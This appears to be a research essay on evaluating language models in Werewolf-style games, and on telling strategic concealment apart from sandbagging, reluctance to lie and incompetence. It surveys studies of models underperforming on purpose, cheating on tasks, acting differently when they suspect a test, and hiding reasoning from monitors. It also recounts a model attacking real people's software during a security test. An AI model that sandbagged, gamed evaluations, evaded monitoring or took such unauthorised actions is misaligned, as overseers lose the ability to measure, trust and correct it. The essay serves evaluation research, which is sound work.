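To find the cause, an experimenter could change how victims are chosen while keeping everything else the same. Werewolf would suit this better than *Among Us*, where an impostor can kill only players in the same room. The experimenter would first measure each model's detection skill in separate games, then put models of different ability on the same village team. The werewolves would choose their victims as usual in half of the games, and the software would choose a villager at random in the other half.

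If the werewolves killed the best detectors more often than chance, and teams with a strong detector won more often under random killing, targeting would be lowering those models' win rates. If the werewolves killed strong detectors more often than chance but the results stayed the same under random killing, the targeting would not be affecting the ranking. The same design would work for an elimination game if the software replaced some early votes with a random draw.

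## Telling concealment from sandbagging, reluctance and incompetence

A model that says little and votes with the crowd may be hiding its strength from rivals, holding back to mislead the evaluator, unwilling to lie or attack, or bad at the game. The log of a single game can look much the same in all four cases.

### What sandbagging means

AI researchers use "sandbagging" to mean underperformance aimed at the evaluator, whereas in everyday English a poker player or golfer can sandbag against opponents. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) defines it as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation", following van der Weij and colleagues (2024). *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) credits their paper with coining the term. Evaluators usually read a low score as a sign that the model lacks an ability. If the model is hiding a dangerous ability, the developer may release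 it with too few safeguards.

Whether a player is underperforming depends on which score the evaluator uses. A strong player that stays quiet while its rivals remove each other, like the disguised shooter in the random truel, raises its win rate, so it isn't underperforming by that score. But if the evaluator also scores how well players sway votes in the early rounds, staying quiet lowers that score. This still isn't sandbagging, because it is meant to hide the player's strength from its rivals.

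### Do models do it?

Van der Weij and colleagues instructed a model to give a wrong answer whenever the right one might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it gave the right answers under other instructions. This shows that a model can underperform selectively, but not that it would do so without being instructed to.

Meinke and colleagues (2024) left more of the choice to the model. They gave it the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. The experimenters had not told it to fail, but they had supplied both the goal and the incentive.

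More recent experiments also put the incentive in the prompt. *Propensities Please* (2026) compares a plain task with the same task introduced as part of a dangerous-capability test. The second version adds a note saying that the model has already answered 10 questions correctly and that any model scoring higher will have the capability removed. Since the task doesn't change, a drop in accuracy is hard to attribute to inability. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when prompts made them more aware of being evaluated.

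These experiments are weak evidence about ordinary games, in which nobody tells the model that winning is dangerous. A model might still infer this, since Google DeepMind openly presents Werewolf as a test of how well models manipulate others.

### How well testers detect it

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models. Some were trained to underperform in certain conditions, while the others were benign but had odd behaviors that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify the models trained to underperform.

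After 160 person-hours, the second team had classified one model correctly. It had made both kinds of mistake, missing one of the two sandbaggers and accusing all three benign models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two out of five right, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model. One team and five models are far too few to estimate an error rate, and models that start sandbagging on their own might be easier or harder to catch.

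Training on a single correct worked example from the same evaluation brought every sandbagger back to full performance. This training sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

The same problem would arise with game-playing agents. One team in the competition that *MINDGAMES* audits reported that its agent won 25% of its games in a simpler form and 16.7% with an extra memory and deduction module that it hadn't yet learned to use. After the agent trained on a stronger model's play, its win rate rose to 45%. The obvious explanation is that it learned from the training, not that it had been sandbagging.

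Another approach comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking an impairment. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains the principle. Somebody who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing, and has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting 10 or fewer. A score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so testing for such avoidance didn't work. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), looks for these position preferences directly but warns that this method might not catch a more sophisticated model.

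The test would be even harder to apply to votes in Werewolf. In a game with eight players, two of them werewolves, a villager who votes at random on the first day would pick a werewolf 2/7 of the time, or 29%, if nobody had died. But the werewolves try to steer votes towards somebody else, so an honest but gullible villager could easily do worse than chance. A fairer baseline is how often other villagers vote for a werewolf after hearing the same debate.

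### Reluctance to lie

Several teams in the *MINDGAMES* competition reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia members. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to a bias towards truthfulness caused by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. It gives no figures for how often the models were reluctant.

Reluctance to lie can't have cost every team many wins. One team reported that its agents won 88% to 96% of their games as mafia, while their win rate as villagers rose from 16% to 60% during development. But the mafia, like the impostors in *Among Us*, can often win without much lying, so a high win rate as mafia doesn't show that a model is willing to lie.

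Some mafia agents gave themselves away because their private reasoning leaked into their public statements, which could be mistaken for honesty. Several teams dealt with this by using software to publish only the part meant for the other players, without retraining the model. If a model lies fluently with that software in place, the earlier leaks were not due to reluctance to lie.

### Silence caused by the software

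Inability includes failures unrelated to strategy, such as the errors in about half of the Secret Mafia games in the competition's final stage. Such failures can look like caution. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that in Game Arena's Werewolf, a model that repeatedly fails to produce a readable move forfeits its turn. Since forfeiting is always legal, someone reading the game log might think the model chose to stay out of the argument.

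The software also cuts the game history to its most recent 75% whenever it becomes too long for the model to read. A villager who ignores a revealing remark from the first day may no longer have access to it. An evaluator should check for forfeited turns and missing history before considering concealment, sandbagging or reluctance.

### Playing for the wrong goal

A model may also look weak because it is trying to do something other than win. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consulted professional poker players on their poker prompt, which tells models to maximise their expected winnings. They say that without this instruction, a model could reasonably protect its chips or try to be entertaining, and its results wouldn't reflect its strength.

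Their Werewolf prompt puts the team's victory ahead of the player's own survival, presumably for a similar reason. Staying quiet may help a villager avoid being killed at night, but the team loses whatever that villager could have contributed.

An experiment at OpenAI suggests that a model's belief about what an evaluation is testing can affect its results more than knowing that it is being evaluated. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose shifted its results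 substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other.

These were safety tests, so the results may not carry over to games. But a model that thinks Werewolf is a test of honesty has a reason to play the werewolf role badly, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. Researchers should therefore define success in the prompt before they try to explain why a model falls short.

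### What each explanation predicts

A tester can separate the explanations by changing one feature of the game at a time. The tester should compare the quality of the model's moves rather than its win rate, because a change to the rules also affects the model's rivals. For example, if rivals can no longer see a strong model's past wins, they may attack it less, and it will win more often without playing differently.

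| Change | Concealment from rivals | Sandbagging | Reluctance | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only two players remain | Sharper | Still weak, if it wants to lose | Sharper if the final needs no lies or attacks | Same, or better because there is less to follow |
| Rivals can't see its actions | Sharper | Same | Same | Same |
| Rivals can't see past results | No longer throws games; may still hide within a game | Same | Same | Same |
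| Model is told that scores don't count | Same, if it still wants to win | Sharper, if it believes this | Same | Same |
| Rules explicitly allow lying | Same | Same | Sharper in roles that need lies | Same |

When only two players remain, no one can form an alliance against the stronger one, so it no longer has a reason to hide its skill. If a jury picks the winner, it has a strong reason to show that skill. A model that is sandbagging to keep its win rate low has to keep playing weakly, because this stage decides who wins.

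Private actions are hidden from rivals but still visible to the evaluator. This privacy lets a player vote and plan more boldly if it is worried about rivals, but doesn't help if it is worried about the evaluator.

If rivals can see past results, a strong player may lose some games on purpose to keep its record unimpressive. Hiding the records removes that incentive, but it also makes looking weak within a game more effective, because no record contradicts it. The evaluator should therefore look at behaviour across a series of games as well as in the early rounds of each one.

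Telling a model that its scores don't count removes its reason to mislead the evaluator, as long as the model believes this. The evaluator should also tell it to keep trying to win, or it may reasonably stop trying.

If a model is reluctant to lie, giving it permission to lie should mostly affect its play as a werewolf or mafia member and make little difference when it plays a villager. A model that is reluctant to attack rivals needs separate permission to accuse them and vote them out.

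### Explanations that are hard to separate

Sandbagging and inability are the hardest to tell apart. The two explanations predict clearly different results only when the model is told that scores don't count, and a suspicious sandbagger may not believe that. Winning the final would be evidence that the model doesn't want to lose, but losing it would prove very little. *Propensities Please* points out that sandbagging is defined relative to what a model can do, which the tester may not know.

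A tester could warn the model that a high score will have unwelcome consequences. A clear drop in its score would show that the model hid some of its ability after the warning, but not that it had been doing so before.

Reluctance and sandbagging can both make a model a poor werewolf and a good villager. A sandbagger might hide only its skill at deception, because that is the dangerous ability. Permission to lie should help a reluctant model, but a sandbagger might see the permission as part of the test. A deeply trained reluctance might also survive the permission, making the model look incapable of lying. A tester could ask the model, outside the game, to write convincing lines for a fictional werewolf. If it does this well, it knows how to lie, but this doesn't explain why it won't lie in the game.

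Concealment and inability can look alike when only two players remain, because a model may play better at that point either because showing its skill is safer or because the game is easier to follow. A better way to tell them apart is to hide the model's actions from its rivals, which makes showing skill safer but doesn't help a confused player.

### A quiet player that wakes up for the final

A model in an elimination game might say almost nothing when five players remain, then make an excellent case for itself in the final two. This behavior fits concealment and is evidence against sandbagging, where a model tries to keep its win rate down. But a reluctant model could behave the same way if the earlier round requires accusing rivals and the final requires only a speech about itself. Incompetence could also explain the behavior if the model writes well but loses track of four rivals and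 their pacts.

A model might also play passively with five players left and sharply at the end by chance. If it played sharply in half of its rounds at random, about a quarter of the finals it reached would show this pattern. The evaluator therefore needs many games to tell whether the pattern occurs more often than expected by chance.

In a game with secret votes, such as *Agent Island*, researchers can start by comparing a model's speeches with its votes in the existing logs. A model that is hiding its strength may give bland speeches but consistently vote against the most dangerous rivals. If its votes are as aimless as its speeches, concealment is less likely.

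The tester could then reload positions with five players left and replay each version 200 times, counting how often the model proposes a target and tries to recruit another player. These invented results show what each explanation might look like:

| Version of the five-player round | Concealment | Reluctance to attack | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Only one trusted ally can hear the model | 70% | 17% | 16% |
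| Rules explicitly allow accusations and lies | 17% | 60% | 14% |
| Model receives an accurate summary of votes and pacts | 18% | 19% | 55% |

With 200 replays of each version, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. Real results would probably be less clear-cut, because a model can be both cautious and confused.

If none of these changes makes a difference, the tester should try telling the model that scores don't count. A model might be willing to win but still hide how persuasive it is in a group. That would also produce a quiet early game and a strong finish, so the final alone can't rule out this kind of sandbagging.

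### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a tester can read it. If a model writes that it will act confused so that nobody votes against it, that is good evidence of concealment. If no such plan appears, that is much weaker evidence that the model isn't hiding anything.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, warns that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are deteriorating. The Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 reports some of the results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best among the models tested was problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

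Deciding to keep quiet for one round presumably takes much less thought than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model might do it without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. Keeping up a disguise against several suspicious rivals is harder and may require some written planning. UK AISI thinks monitoring is still useful, especially when misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is difficult to hide.

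According to 凤凰网科技, recent models are better than older ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI gives no figures for how often models do this without instructions. A game prompt that tells players to keep their role secret could accidentally lead them to leave it out of their private reasoning too, so the prompt should say that private reasoning is exempt.

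Even clear reasoning may not show why a model acted as it did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

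Asking a model to explain its play afterwards has similar limits. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that when models admitted to actions it counted as cheating, they often said the actions were allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Similarly, a player that calls its silence "strategic" may have been silent because it was confused. Its explanation is more convincing if it also predicts what the model does when the rules change.

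### When the model suspects a test

Changing the instructions is also less useful if the model doubts them. A model that suspects it is being evaluated may not believe a tester who says the scores don't count. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, 96% of runs included the model considering whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

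A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, a judging system found that the model's internal belief that it was being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

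*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights, September '25*, a digest of recent research, describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' written reasoning. Removing signs that the model suspected a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while adding such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. If the effect carries over to games, a model that suspects an honesty test may lie less as a werewolf and seem more reluctant to deceive than it would be elsewhere.

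*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial environment. It also fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears to, because the added line both announced a test and hinted at what it measured.

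The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and on what it infers the evaluator wants. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI systems for deception, expects more capable models to be better at hiding any suspicion that they are being tested. If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, a tester still can't assume that the model didn't suspect one.

### The cost of each mistake

An evaluator who calls every quiet player a sandbagger will wrongly accuse many who are good or just weak. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 weak-looking players are sandbagging, and that a check catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the others. It flags 40 sandbaggers and 190 other players, so only about one accusation in six is right. This hypothetical check does much better than the testers did in the audit by Taylor and colleagues.

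A developer who mistakes a model's successful bluffing for dishonesty towards the evaluator might train it to be more open in games. This would lower its win rate without fixing a real problem. Falsely accusing a model also wastes the tester's time, which matters when an audit of five models takes hundreds of hours.

The opposite mistake is to treat real underperformance as clever play. In the example, 10 sandbaggers pass the check along with 760 other players. This hardly matters for a leaderboard followed for entertainment, but it matters a great deal if a developer uses the same games to show that a model can't manipulate people, because each of those 10 models would seem safer than it is.

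A developer in that position can act without settling the model's motives. It can treat the model's best play under any version of the rules as evidence of what the model can do, after checking the result on fresh games, because the best of several noisy results is partly luck. For the short term, Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend training models on the evaluation task to remove any sandbagging, detected or not.

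Even when evaluators know how well a model can play, whether to trust it also depends on whom it hid its skill from. Hiding skill from rivals is within the rules of the game, but a model that hid it from the developer may do the same in the next safety test.
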